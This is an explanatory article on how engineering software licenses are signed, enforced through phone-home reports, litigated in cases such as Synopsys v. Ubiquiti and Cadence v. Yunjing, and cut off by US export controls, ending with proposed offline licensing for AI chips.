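The result matches the license line, so the program accepts the signature, 16. If the customer edits the line so that it reduces to 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the program rejects the edited line. To sign that line, the customer would need Tarn's secret, 7. Anyone can work it out here because 33 is easily factored into 3 × 11. A real key uses a number of 600 digits or more, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a number that large.

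A forger can therefore no longer get the signing key by studying the program. Forgery is still possible if someone steals the key, or if the checking code has a flaw like the one in CodeMeter in 2020. Old versions of the program also still accept the old codes.

### What they cannot fix

A signature protects the license file but not the program that reads it. Code on the customer's machine has to act on the result of the signature check, just as it has to act on a denial from the license server. A program altered to skip the check or ignore its result, usually called a "cracked" copy, will run without a valid signature. Tarn could sign the program as well, but other software on the customer's machine would have to check that signature, and the customer could alter that software too.

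Lawsuits often involve both forged license keys and altered programs. A cracked program may still check for a license file, so the person who altered it supplies a counterfeit one. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether someone forged a key that the original program would accept or changed the program to accept an invalid one.

### Software that reports its users

Vendors that cannot prevent forgery can try to detect it. Synopsys and Cadence include code in their software that sends a phone-home report when use appears to be unlicensed.

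A vendor can detect a forged license even when the program accepts it. Synopsys' *Complaint* in one of its lawsuits describes the company as the only source of legitimate keys for its software, so Synopsys should be able to recognize a key it never issued. Tarn could do the same by comparing each report with its list of licenses. If it had sold a customer four copies of the router, a report of a license for 40 would stand out. Cadence says its system detects tampering.

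The reports can include MAC and IP addresses, the server's name, user names and email addresses, which identify the machine and often the person using it. Each report records one use of the software, so the number of reports is not the number of users or stolen copies. An engineer who opens a program three times a day would produce about 60 reports a month if the software reported every start.

### Synopsys v. Ubiquiti

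In February 2017 Synopsys sued Ubiquiti, a maker of networking equipment that also designs chips. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Pending Motions* summarizes the allegations, which never went to trial.

According to Synopsys, Ubiquiti project lead Ching-Han Tsai approached the company in September 2013 and soon expressed interest in 21 licenses. In November, Synopsys granted a 90-day evaluation license for one program, to run on two computers in San Jose. A week later, Tsai asked Synopsys to move the license to another machine because the first host ID was wrong. In April and May 2014, Synopsys also issued temporary keys to a Ubiquiti subsidiary with a branch in Taiwan. Each key was tied to a host ID, allowed one or two copies to run at once and expired within two to four weeks.

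Synopsys alleged that Ubiquiti used these talks to get the software and had been running it with counterfeit keys since at least February 2014. Synopsys said the subsidiary's employees began using counterfeit keys within days of receiving genuine ones. It counted at least 39,000 such uses, linked to at least 15 names, including 66 by Tsai. It said it discovered the uses in March 2016 and that they continued after it sent a cease-and-desist notice in May.

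If these allegations are right, the host IDs, the cap on copies and the expiry dates in the genuine keys restricted only the people who used those keys.

In a later ruling, *Order Adjudicating Discovery Dispute Regarding Disclosure of Confidential Information to Defense Expert*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that Synopsys based its piracy claims largely on phone-home data.

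### Why a server's address does not locate its user

Synopsys sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids bypassing the technical controls on copyrighted works. US copyright law does not cover acts entirely abroad, so both sides cared where the software had been used.

Beeler (2018), the judge who handled disputes over evidence in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*, gave figures that neither side contested. Of about 39,000 phone-home records, only 626, or 1.6 percent, had an IP address in the United States. The others had addresses in Taiwan. Ubiquiti therefore argued that all but 626 of the alleged acts had happened entirely outside the United States.

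Synopsys replied that the addresses belonged to servers. Ubiquiti had installed the software in Taiwan, and employees could use it by logging in to one of three servers from their own computers. The phone-home report then contained the server's MAC address and host name, and the name of the user's account on the server. Synopsys said the report also included the server's IP address and country. An engineer in San Jose would therefore produce the same kind of record as one in Taipei. Both sides agreed that Tsai had sometimes used the software in this way from the United States.

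The 626 records therefore do not measure use in the United States. Actual use could be far higher. In principle it could also be lower, because somebody in Taiwan might have logged in to an American machine.

Synopsys wanted to inspect Ubiquiti's computers. Beeler ruled that Ubiquiti could not refuse merely because most of them were in Taiwan, but she did not approve any particular inspection. The companies still had to agree on a method that considered the burden on Ubiquiti and the confidentiality of its data.

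They also disagreed about what counted as an act of circumvention, and Beeler discussed two hypothetical cases. In the first, an employee in the United States logs in to a server in Taiwan and runs a key generator there to get into the software. Beeler compared this with an earlier case in which a court held that a television viewer who pressed the record button made the recording, even though the cable company stored it elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the employee might be circumventing the control from the United States.

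In the second case, which Ubiquiti proposed, somebody abroad alters the program once so that it never checks for a key again, and employees in the United States then use it. Ubiquiti argued that only the alteration would break the law. On that theory, thousands of phone-home records might come from a single act in Taiwan. Beeler did not have to decide whether this was right, and neither company had explained exactly how anyone had bypassed the license check.

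### The spyware counterclaims

Ubiquiti and its subsidiary responded with counterclaims, describing what Synopsys called piracy tracking as spyware. Orrick (2018), the judge in the case, summarized their complaints and ruled on most of them in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*.

The two companies said Synopsys had hidden code from a company called SmartFlow in its software. The code allegedly collected user names, email addresses, system logs and other confidential information, some of it from parts of their systems unrelated to Synopsys' programs. A related firm, ITCA, emailed Ubiquiti's chief executive in May 2016 and tried to make the company pay what Ubiquiti called exorbitant fees. They said Synopsys often misidentified users as unlicensed. They also accused it of waiting two and a half years to contact them so it could claim more in back fees.

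Synopsys had evidence that it had disclosed the reporting. It said that to download the software in December 2013, Tsai would have had to click through a notice that the products communicated with Synopsys to detect piracy and that Synopsys would use the information to pursue infringers. Ubiquiti disputed whether anyone had clicked to agree, and argued that the notice could not cover data from unrelated parts of Ubiquiti's systems.

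In March 2018, Orrick rejected the argument that the companies had no case because they had installed the software voluntarily. Hidden code could still go beyond what they had authorized, and in 2014 a court had let the manufacturer Flextronics pursue a similar claim against PTC. But the companies had not shown a loss of at least $5,000, as the federal computer-crime law required. The cost of investigating Synopsys' accusations did not count, because they would have had to pay it anyway to defend themselves. They also had not shown that the code damaged their computers or that the addresses and user names it collected had economic value.

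Orrick also found the fraud theory implausible. It required Synopsys to lure the companies into an evaluation, expecting them to keep using the software after their licenses expired, and then charge them for it. He dismissed the subsidiary's contested claims but let it revise most of them. The claims it could revise included trespass and racketeering, according to Midpage, a case-law service.

The ruling did not settle how much data a vendor may collect. A customer that could show a large enough loss or damage to its systems might have gotten further in court.

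The customers' complaint about delay is also plausible, because a vendor that can seek money for each recorded use gains from letting the records accumulate. Synopsys, however, said it discovered the use only in March 2016 and contacted Ubiquiti within two months. No court decided which version was right.

### How the Ubiquiti case ended

Law360's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al* reported that in June 2018 Judge Orrick allowed Synopsys to add racketeering allegations, saying there was enough evidence that Ubiquiti might have willfully ignored its employees' misconduct. In October, Synopsys asked the judge to punish Ubiquiti for allegedly destroying tens of thousands of relevant files. Ubiquiti said the destruction was unintentional, according to Law360.

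The companies settled on 17 January 2019. Ubiquiti Networks (2019) told investors that it had paid Synopsys $18 million and accepted a permanent injunction against unlicensed use of Synopsys' software. Neither side admitted liability. A week later, Orrick (2019) dismissed all claims on both sides for good in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Ubiquiti Networks, Inc. et al*, so no court ruled on whether Ubiquiti had used counterfeit keys or whether the monitoring was lawful.

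### A license for use in one country

Vendors sometimes limit where a license can be used. Synopsys lets people use a node-locked license only while physically present at the machine, which rules out the remote logins described in the Ubiquiti case. The license terms for its security-testing tools define a "Territory" as the countries or areas named in the purchase agreement. The software may have no way to check whether customers follow these contract terms.

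Synopsys' 2019 lawsuit against the chip company InnoGrit concerned a license of this kind. Xensam's *Synopsys Sues Multi-National Company for Piracy & Deploying Software Out of Region*, a blog post from a company that sells license management software, says InnoGrit could use the software only in China. Synopsys accused it of using the software at its San Jose, California, office. According to Xensam, the protections included a limit on the number of licenses and a check on the MAC addresses of InnoGrit's computers to establish where they were.

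A MAC address contains no information about location, so this kind of check can only compare a computer's address with those of machines the vendor believes are in China. It fails if the customer ships one of those machines abroad or gives a computer elsewhere the same address.

Synopsys said InnoGrit had done the latter. According to the law blog internetcases, a court noted on 26 June 2019 that InnoGrit had manually changed the MAC addresses of 11 computers in the United States, which helped it get around the protections. Investigators had also found a file for cracking the software, from an Iranian piracy website, and a key generator from a Chinese one. The court found that Synopsys could prove a DMCA violation, which was an assessment of the strength of its case and not a trial verdict.

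The evidence about the 11 computers came from a forensic examination of InnoGrit's own machines. A phone-home report would have listed the false MAC addresses, though an American IP address in the same report might have raised suspicion.

Even an accurate phone-home report may not settle whether the user had permission. Synopsys accused AzurEngine, a start-up in San Diego, of using counterfeit keys thousands of times, again on the basis of phone-home data. AzurEngine said a partner in China had supplied licensed access, according to Midpage's *Synopsys, Inc. v. AzurEngine Technologies*. In 2019, a court rejected AzurEngine's argument that the relevant conduct had taken place in China.

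### Cadence v. Yunjing

Ubiquiti had evaluation licenses, but Yunjing, a group of Chinese companies that makes robot vacuum cleaners under the name Narwal, says it was never a Cadence customer. Cadence sued Yunjing in California in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) sets out the evidence so far.

Cadence alleges that Yunjing's staff obtained cracked copies of its chip-design software from file-sharing sites and ran them with counterfeit license files. It produced phone-home records with at least 80 usernames linked to Narwal email accounts. According to Cadence, these users ran its software without permission more than 200,000 times between January 2022 and July 2025. It says it has been asking Yunjing in writing for an audit since at least 2024, and that Yunjing has not complied.

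The 200,000 uses are consistent with ordinary daily work, although the total sounds like mass copying. Across 80 usernames and 43 months, they average about 58 per username a month, or fewer than three per working day.

Yunjing's lawyer said that the companies have no staff, equipment or operations in the United States and that their policies forbid unlicensed software. But in answer to Cadence's questions, Yunjing said that any Cadence software used on its computers came from an outside website. It said the site's installer ran automatically, without giving anyone a chance to accept Cadence's license agreement, and that people could install and use the software offline.

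On 17 March 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín refused to dismiss the case, but she did not find that Yunjing had used the software illegally. To avoid dismissal, Cadence needed only plausible claims and evidence that, if uncontradicted, would show the court had authority over Yunjing.

Martínez-Olguín accepted that Yunjing could be bound by a contract nobody there had read. The installer had clicked "I agree" automatically, and by choosing to use that installer, Yunjing had outwardly accepted the terms. In 2021 a federal court in Pennsylvania had reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by Ansys, because the user had paid nothing for the software. She disagreed that a contract required payment in money.

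Yunjing also argued that employees could not bind the company without its approval. Cadence responded by citing Narwal's job advertisements for engineers skilled in Cadence software. The advertisements and the 80 usernames suggested that the company knew what its staff were using and had accepted it.

Her ruling on location could remove the difficulty Synopsys faced with Ubiquiti's servers. She held that the access control consisted of both the license manager on the user's server and the license file. Cadence creates its license files in San Jose, so bypassing the system counted as an act within the United States even if every computer involved was in China. A vendor that can rely on this reasoning does not need to show where the user was.

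Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* considers the result right but its implications sweeping, because US copyright holders could claim the law's protection worldwide if part of their access control runs through a US server. Other courts may disagree, and judges already differ on the contract question, as the Pennsylvania case shows.

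The judge scheduled a case management conference for 2 April 2026, and no later ruling on the merits appears to have been published. One of the Yunjing companies has meanwhile filed two antitrust lawsuits in China against Cadence's subsidiaries there.

### What a recorded use can cost

Under the DMCA, a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If it counts each phone-home record as a separate act, the number of records largely determines how much a defendant could owe.

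| Defendant | Uses alleged | Range at $200 to $2,500 each | Amount paid or awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquiti | 39,000 | $7.8 million to $97.5 million | $18 million, in a settlement |
| Sunlune | 11,000 | $2.2 million to $27.5 million | $27.5 million, awarded by a judge |
| Yunjing | 200,000 | $40 million to $500 million | None so far |

Sunlune, a chip-design company, was a paying customer of Synopsys. According to Midpage's *Synopsys, Inc. v. Sunlune Corporation*, it had licensed only some of Synopsys' programs and used counterfeit keys to exceed those licenses and open other programs. The judge awarded the maximum, Robertson (2024) reported in *Synopsys awarded $27.5 million in US copyright infringement suit over software licensing*. The $27.5 million is exactly 11,000 times $2,500, although Synopsys' analysis suggested there might have been about 15,000 uses. Sunlune never appeared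 in court through a lawyer, so the award is weak evidence of how well such counts would survive a challenge.

Ubiquiti's settlement comes to about $460 per alleged use, near the lower end of the range. The companies may have weighed the arguments over location and what counted as an act, and the cost of a trial.

Ubiquiti's theory that a single alteration is a single act matters most to defendants with many records. If a court accepted it in full, a vendor could be awarded at most $2,500 for one alteration, however often people used the altered program afterwards. The vendor would have to rely on other claims, such as ordinary copyright infringement or breach of contract.

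### How an audit runs

A vendor usually has other options before it sues. Cadence's license agreement requires users to keep full and accurate records of their use. Cadence may audit those records, make users correct any problems and charge them for any unpaid fees.

Suppose Tarn has a similar agreement with its customer, which pays for four copies of the router. An audit might run as follows:

1. Tarn receives a phone-home report from a machine whose host ID appears in none of the licenses it has issued.
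2. It writes to the customer, cites the audit clause and describes what it has found.
3. It requests the license files in use, the license server's logs, and a list of the machines on which the router is installed.
4. It compares these with its sales records. The logs show that up to seven copies ran at once during the past two years.
5. The customer can dispute the finding. The extra copies may belong to a contractor with its own license, or a Tarn salesperson may have supplied a temporary file.
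6. If the shortfall stands, the two sides negotiate. At $50,000 per copy a year, three extra copies for two years would cost $300,000. Tarn might reduce the bill if the customer bought more licenses for the future.

An audit can find overuse that produces no phone-home report, but most of the evidence comes from the customer. A dishonest administrator could edit or delete the server's logs before Tarn asked for them. The same problem can arise in a lawsuit, as when Synopsys accused Ubiquiti of destroying files, but there a judge can at least impose penalties.

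A vendor that fears losing evidence can ask a court to act quickly. Synopsys sought a temporary restraining order and faster access to evidence from AzurEngine. *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion for TRO*, by Mingrone, Uriarte and Sokova, made the same requests in Synopsys's 2021 case against the University of Rhode Island.

Paying customers have a strong reason to cooperate, because they will need Tarn to sign new license files. A customer whose annual license expires with a chip design half finished can hardly switch to another vendor's tools. Even honest customers therefore have reason to fear audits, since they may pay a disputed bill to avoid an interruption. A company that has never been a customer doesn't depend on the vendor, so it can ignore a letter, as Cadence says Yunjing did, and leave the vendor to decide whether to sue.

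Long-standing customers can also end up in court. Xensam (2019) describes a lawsuit by Synopsys against Fortinet, a network-security company that had been buying licenses since 2005. Synopsys said Fortinet was allowed to run only one copy of an application at a time and had bypassed the license system to run more.

Law firms advertise to people who receive such letters. Vondran Legal tells recipients of a letter from Synopsys to contact the firm before replying, because admitting fault could lead to large fines and damages. The firm is looking for clients, but the advice makes sense for anyone whose explanation could later become evidence. It also makes audits harder to resolve informally, because a customer that has made an honest mistake will be slower to admit it if the vendor can count each use as a separate violation.

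Vendors have a reasonable answer to some of these objections. Once Tarn has signed a license file, it cannot see what happens on the customer's machines. Without phone-home reports, it would have to audit customers at random or trust all of them, and honest firms would compete with rivals that used the same expensive tools without paying. That justifies collecting enough information to identify an unlicensed copy, but it does not obviously justify collecting data from unrelated parts of a customer's systems or hiding the code that collects it.

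### Phone-home reports miss offline use

A phone-home report reaches the vendor only if the machine can connect to the internet and the reporting code still works. A customer can block the connection, keep the machine on an isolated network or use a copy with the reporting code removed. Chip designers often isolate their networks anyway, to protect confidential designs.

The reports therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people use the software illegally offline. Suppose Tarn receives reports about 80 unlicensed users. The total is 160 if half of all unlicensed users work on machines that can report, but 800 if only one in ten does. Tarn would receive the same reports in either case.

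Tarn also can't assume that the people it detects are typical. People who want to avoid detection have a reason to stay offline, so the reports probably overrepresent careless users. The lawsuits are an even narrower sample, since vendors sue only some of those they detect.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If the number of reports fell by half in a year, unlicensed use might have fallen, or a new cracked version without the reporting code might have replaced the old one.

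Yunjing said its copies could run without the internet. The 200,000 uses in Cadence's records came from machines that did connect, so the records would not include any other machines at the company that ran the same software offline.

To find offline users, a vendor needs evidence from outside the software. A former employee might report them, or an engineer might ask for technical help with a program their employer never bought. Narwal's job advertisements were public, and they would have been equally good evidence if none of its computers had ever contacted Cadence.

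## Government cut-offs of engineering software

A government that restricts exports may want even fully paid customers to stop using the software, whereas a vendor that catches an unlicensed user usually wants to be paid. The government has to work through the vendor, which can refuse to renew licenses, withhold updates and support, or disable copies already installed on customers' machines. For about six weeks in 2025, the US government cut Chinese customers off from the leading chip-design software. The vendors took the first two measures, but there is no sign that they disabled installed copies.

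### What the vendors stopped

On 23 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, wrote to Cadence and Siemens. According to Cadence's regulatory filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, the company needed an export license to supply chip-design software and technology if any party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere. An export license is a government permit, separate from the signed license file that a program needs to run. The Bureau cited the risk of military use.

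Synopsys had not received a letter when it reported its quarterly results on 28 May. It received one the next morning and withdrew the financial forecasts it had just published (Synopsys, 2025). The three companies together held 74 percent of the world market in 2024, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025), so a Chinese chip designer could not easily switch to another large supplier.

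The government can send such letters without first publishing a new rule, and they bind the company that receives them. They had traditionally named particular customers. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called these letters a novel use of the tool because they treated China itself as the risk.

Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). According to *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions*, the ban covered every customer in the country, including employees of international companies there. Siemens restricted access to the software and technology named in its letter, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Siemens, 2025).

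The Bureau withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after its first letters and 34 days after its letter to Synopsys. Synopsys (2025) said that day that it was working to restore access. Cadence was also restoring access for its affected customers, according to the filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. On 3 July, Siemens' second notice titled *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) announced that full access was back and that sales and support had resumed.

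### Licenses already issued

The best account of what happened to installed copies comes from Trey Campbell, Synopsys' head of investor relations, who spoke to investors on 4 June (*Synopsys at Bank of America Conference*, 2025). An analyst asked whether Chinese customers could keep using the software they had, and for how long.

Campbell said that contracts for design software typically run two and a half to three and a half years, but that Synopsys issues keys for only one year at a time. Customers could therefore keep using the tools until their current keys expired. If the restrictions stayed in place, all of them would "go dark" within about 355 days, depending on their renewal dates.

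These customers' keys could keep working for up to a year after a cut-off. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, about 9 percent of Synopsys' annual keys in China came up for renewal during the 34-day restriction, and a six-month restriction would have affected half of them. It is unclear from the companies' announcements whether any customer's key expired during that time. Campbell was speaking only about Synopsys, so Cadence and Siemens may issue keys on a different schedule.

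TrendForce repeats a more optimistic conclusion from the Chinese website Mydrivers, that customers could use the tools at least until their contracts ended and then keep using them without updates. This conflicts with what Campbell said, because a customer with two years left on its contract would still have needed a new key within twelve months, and Synopsys could not supply one.

Suppose Tarn had received such a letter on 29 May 2026 about the customer whose license file appeared earlier. The table shows when the customer would notice each refusal.

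| What Tarn refuses to do | When it affects the customer |
|---|---|
| Renew the router license | On 31 December, 216 days later |
| Renew the timing license | Never, because it is permanent |
| Sign a license file for a new server | When the current server fails |
| Fix bugs | When the customer runs into a serious one |
| Supply new design data | When a project needs it |

The case in the third row could be the most serious, because if the server failed, the customer would lose the use of the router and the timing program on the same day, even if the licenses had not expired. A customer with a dongle or a triad could keep working without a new file, so ordinary precautions against hardware failure would also protect against some effects of a government cut-off.

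The May 2025 restrictions came without a comment period. Campbell said that earlier restrictions had usually come with one of four to twelve weeks. A customer could use that time to download everything it might need and perhaps to renew early to get a new key for another year.

### Updates, support and new designs

A cut-off of support takes effect at once, but customers may not notice it for months. Synopsys stopped fixing bugs and supplying updates for its Chinese customers. Campbell said they could keep using the ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as IP, that they had already downloaded for their own chips, but could not download more. Synopsys's special-purpose computers for testing designs would also keep running, but without updates or software fixes.

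A team near the end of a project could probably finish if it had already installed its tools and downloaded its blocks, but a team about to start might lack a block it needed or hesitate to commit to tools that might stop working halfway through.

Vendors restored some of this support before the government lifted the restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China* reported that Chinese engineers said in June they could reach the Synopsys and Cadence support sites again. A Chinese blogger quoted in Schnitger Corporation's *Movement in the EDA/China saga?* (2025) said the Synopsys site still blocked software downloads and technical questions, and took the partial reopening as a diplomatic signal. TrendForce, citing Reuters' sources, reported that by mid-June Synopsys had also resumed selling some hardware and IP in China, but not its main design tools. The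 evidence for this stage is thinner than for the start and end of the restrictions, because it comes from unnamed sources and social media.

The companies' earnings calls give some idea of the damage. China's share of Cadence's revenue fell from 11 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, its finance chief said in the *CDNS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Growth elsewhere more than made up for the decline. Synopsys did worse, and its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, told investors that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new designs in China, according to a transcript of a later earnings call (Synopsys, 2025).

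Synopsys' revenue from IP fell 7.7 percent from a year earlier, to $428 million. Futurum Group's *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025* argues that the effects outlasted the ban because customers hesitated to sign multi-year contracts. But Synopsys also blamed problems at a large chip manufacturer and its own product decisions. In the quarter that ended in April, its revenue in China was already down 28 percent from a year earlier, a drop that Campbell attributed largely to earlier restrictions on advanced chips. These figures also measure sales rather than use, and a customer that put off a purchase might still have been running its installed tools every day.

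The restrictions therefore ended before most annual keys could have expired, but they still seem to have affected customers' plans, because a company starting a two-year chip project knew it might not receive its next key.

### Disabling installed copies

Cadence described its letter as covering exports, re-exports and transfers within China, and did not mention copies already running there. Campbell also assumed in his answer that customers would keep using the tools until their keys expired, so Synopsys evidently did not plan to switch them off.

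Canceling a Chinese company's licenses would have been hard anyway, because a company facing a US cut-off would have had good reason not to install the file that canceled them.

Campbell described a narrower form of control. Since an earlier US rule, Synopsys has sold customers in China a version of Fusion Compiler, one of its main design programs, that does not work for chips with gate-all-around transistors, which are found in the most advanced processors. He said the company could manage what the tool allowed "when it calls back to us."

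He didn't explain what happens on a network with no outside connection. If the restriction is built into the license or the program, isolation makes no difference. If it depends on a reply from Synopsys, it holds only if the program keeps the restricted function disabled when no reply arrives. In either case, Synopsys limited the product at the time of sale, which is easier than taking a function away from a customer who already has it.

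### Huawei, SMIC and Mikron

A government can also cut off particular companies. The US Entity List names organizations that need a special license to receive American goods, software or technology. The US added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to the list in 2019.

Refusing licenses to a listed company works only if the vendor's systems enforce the refusal, and Cadence's did so only partly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, issued in July 2025, found that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron had all downloaded Cadence software between September 2016 and December 2021, after the government had listed them. Cadence had procedures for ending business with listed customers, but gaps in its systems still let them download software.

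The three companies did not receive the keys needed to run most of the software they downloaded. The license check thus limited the harm from a failure elsewhere, since a program without a key is of little use unless the customer finds a counterfeit one. The order contains no evidence on whether any of the three looked for counterfeit keys. It also contains no explanation for the remaining downloads, some of which may have come with keys, while others may not have needed any.

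The order covers what Cadence supplied after each listing. It does not establish how long the keys Huawei already held kept working, so it cannot show when, or whether, Huawei's installed Cadence tools stopped running. Its account also ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the Mikron downloads are evidence about one listed company, not about the much wider withdrawal of Western suppliers from Russia that followed.

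### A university under another name

Cadence's more serious violation involved a customer that received genuine products through ordinary sales. The US government put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List on 18 February 2015, because it had used American parts to build supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told staff the same day that sales to the university would now require an export license. But Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university, under the customer name Central South CAD Center, until September 2020.

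The order lists 56 sales and loans of hardware, software and IP to this customer, worth about $45.3 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, also lists at least 56 exports, although the department's press release gives the number as 59. University staff downloaded software and IP from Cadence's websites.

Cadence had many chances to notice the center's link to the university. Its customer database listed the center at 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, an address that does not exist, while 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Its staff addressed training course invitations for the center's employees to the university. In 2020 a credit manager reported finding almost nothing about the center in English, and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. The subsidiary then exported another $15.6 million of products to the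 center.

Some Cadence employees hid what they knew. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes a May 2015 email in which the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the center's name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Sales staff earned commissions on the account.

One technician who visited the site said the customer had no email or internet access there because of strict military rules. Phone-home reports could not have reached Cadence from there. Even if they had, they would probably have shown a paying customer using the products it had bought, because the false information was in the sales records.

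Short licenses would not have helped either. With annual keys, Cadence could have ended the university's use of its software within a year of the listing by not issuing new ones. But Cadence kept treating the center as an eligible customer, so it supplied the center for more than five and a half years. Cadence's American lawyers found the center's connection to the university in September 2020, when a change in export rules led them to look more closely at customers. The government did not warn Cadence about the center until November 2021, and it added the center's name to the Entity List in June 2022, more than seven years after it had listed the university.

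Within weeks of stopping sales to the center, Cadence was arranging to move the center's contracts to Phytium, a chip company that shared some personnel with the center. Cadence had confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, but one employee called the two "the same customer." Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred to Phytium software and IP that the center had received illegally. It halted business with Phytium on 31 March 2021, about a week before the government listed Phytium too.

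In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval, and to pay about $141 million in combined penalties, roughly three times the value of what it had supplied.

Cadence had also lent the center hardware. In November 2020, an analyst asked what to do about a loan that was about to expire. A sales director replied that the customer's projects were using all the borrowed machines and that it would be very difficult to take them back without a replacement. A vice president wrote that the first priority was to keep the customer happy.

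## A renewable license for a disconnected AI chip

If the machines Cadence lent out had needed a new signed license every week, the company could have stopped them without collecting them, by sending no more licenses. Researchers have proposed this arrangement, called offline licensing, for AI chips. A chip computes only while it holds an unspent signed license. It does not need a live connection to the issuer, because someone can bring it the licenses on a memory stick.

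*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chipmaker could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. Petrie credits the idea to two January 2024 reports, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers and one by Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, and supplies the technical detail they left out. His design is still a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and classed off-switches built into chips as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

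### How a chip would spend a license

Petrie's license is a small file that names one chip, carries a license number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular pulses that time a chip's work. An invented one might look like this:

```
DEVICE   7f3a90c211d8
LICENSE  12
CYCLES   1000000000000000
SIGN     <...>
```

A regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is in the firmware, which the chipmaker signs with a key of its own. The chip then goes through these steps:

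1. At startup, the hardware checks that the chipmaker signed the firmware and that its version is not older than the minimum recorded on the chip.
2. The firmware looks for a stored license. The license must name this chip, have a higher number than any the chip has already used, allow a sensible number of cycles and carry the regulator's signature.
3. If no license passes, the chip shows an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.
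4. If a license passes, the chip records its number as spent and then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

In step 4, the chip records the number before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, an owner could cut the power between the two actions and use the license again.

Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. If the chip runs at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, that lasts about a week:

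```
10^15 / (1.7 x 10^9) = 588,000 seconds = 6.8 days
```

The chip has to record spent numbers in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. Suppose a chip has 100 and burns one for each license. For the fuses to last five years, each license must last about 18 days, which means allowing about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. If a regulator wanted to keep 6.8-day licenses, the chip would need 268 fuses.

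Restarts use up fuses faster, because the meter loses the rest of a license when the power goes off. A chip that restarts every 30 days would use a full 18-day license and then 12 days of a second one. At two licenses a month, the 100 fuses would last just over four years instead of five. The regulator would then have to sign a very long final license or let a working chip go dead.

### Counting cycles instead of days

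A borrowed software license ends on a date, so a disconnected laptop has to rely on a clock that its user can set back. Petrie's license for AI chips is measured in clock cycles, so the chip doesn't need to keep track of the date. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track the time a chip spends in use. A chip probably also has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

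The drawback is that an unused license never expires. If a regulator signs one in January and the owner leaves the chip idle, the same 6.8 days of work are still available in December. The revocation lag therefore has no limit in days, although the amount of work the owner can do is fixed. That may be enough for a regulator concerned with the total computing that goes into a large AI model, but it is less useful to a government that wants all work to stop on a particular day.

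An idle chip keeps its unopened licenses, but it may lose the rest of the one it has started. If the chip is switched off, the remainder is lost. If it stays on, it keeps using up the license only if the meter counts every clock tick, rather than just those during which the chip is working. If a power cut hits an honest owner's 10,000 chips when each is halfway through a license, the owner therefore loses 34,000 chip-days of paid-for or approved work.

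O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list arithmetic operations, transfers to memory and energy use as other quantities a license could meter, and point out that using several at once would make the meter harder to fool. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a license for a fixed amount of computing or a fixed time, possibly with an expiry date. An expiry date would stop anyone from keeping an unused license indefinitely, but the chip would then need a clock it could trust.

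### How the chip compares with licensed software

The chip license is closest to a borrowed software license, since both store a record on a disconnected machine that by itself keeps the machine working. Most of the chip license's other features also have counterparts in software licensing.

| Engineering software | AI chip under offline licensing | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed license | License stored on the chip | Use ends it instead of a date, and there is no shared pool to return it to |
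| Host ID, such as a network card address | Device ID | The owner can often change the first but should find the second very hard to change |
| Expiry date | Cycle allowance | No clock is needed, but an unopened license keeps |
| Quorum of two servers out of three | Signatures from several regulators | The quorum protects the issuing of licenses instead of the count of copies |
| Early return | Switching the chip off | This destroys the current allowance but leaves any stored licenses usable |
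| Phone-home report | Signed report from the chip on its firmware and spent licenses | The issuer can refuse the next license until the report arrives |
| Audit | Inspection of the chips | Inspectors look for missing or altered chips instead of relying on the owner's logs |

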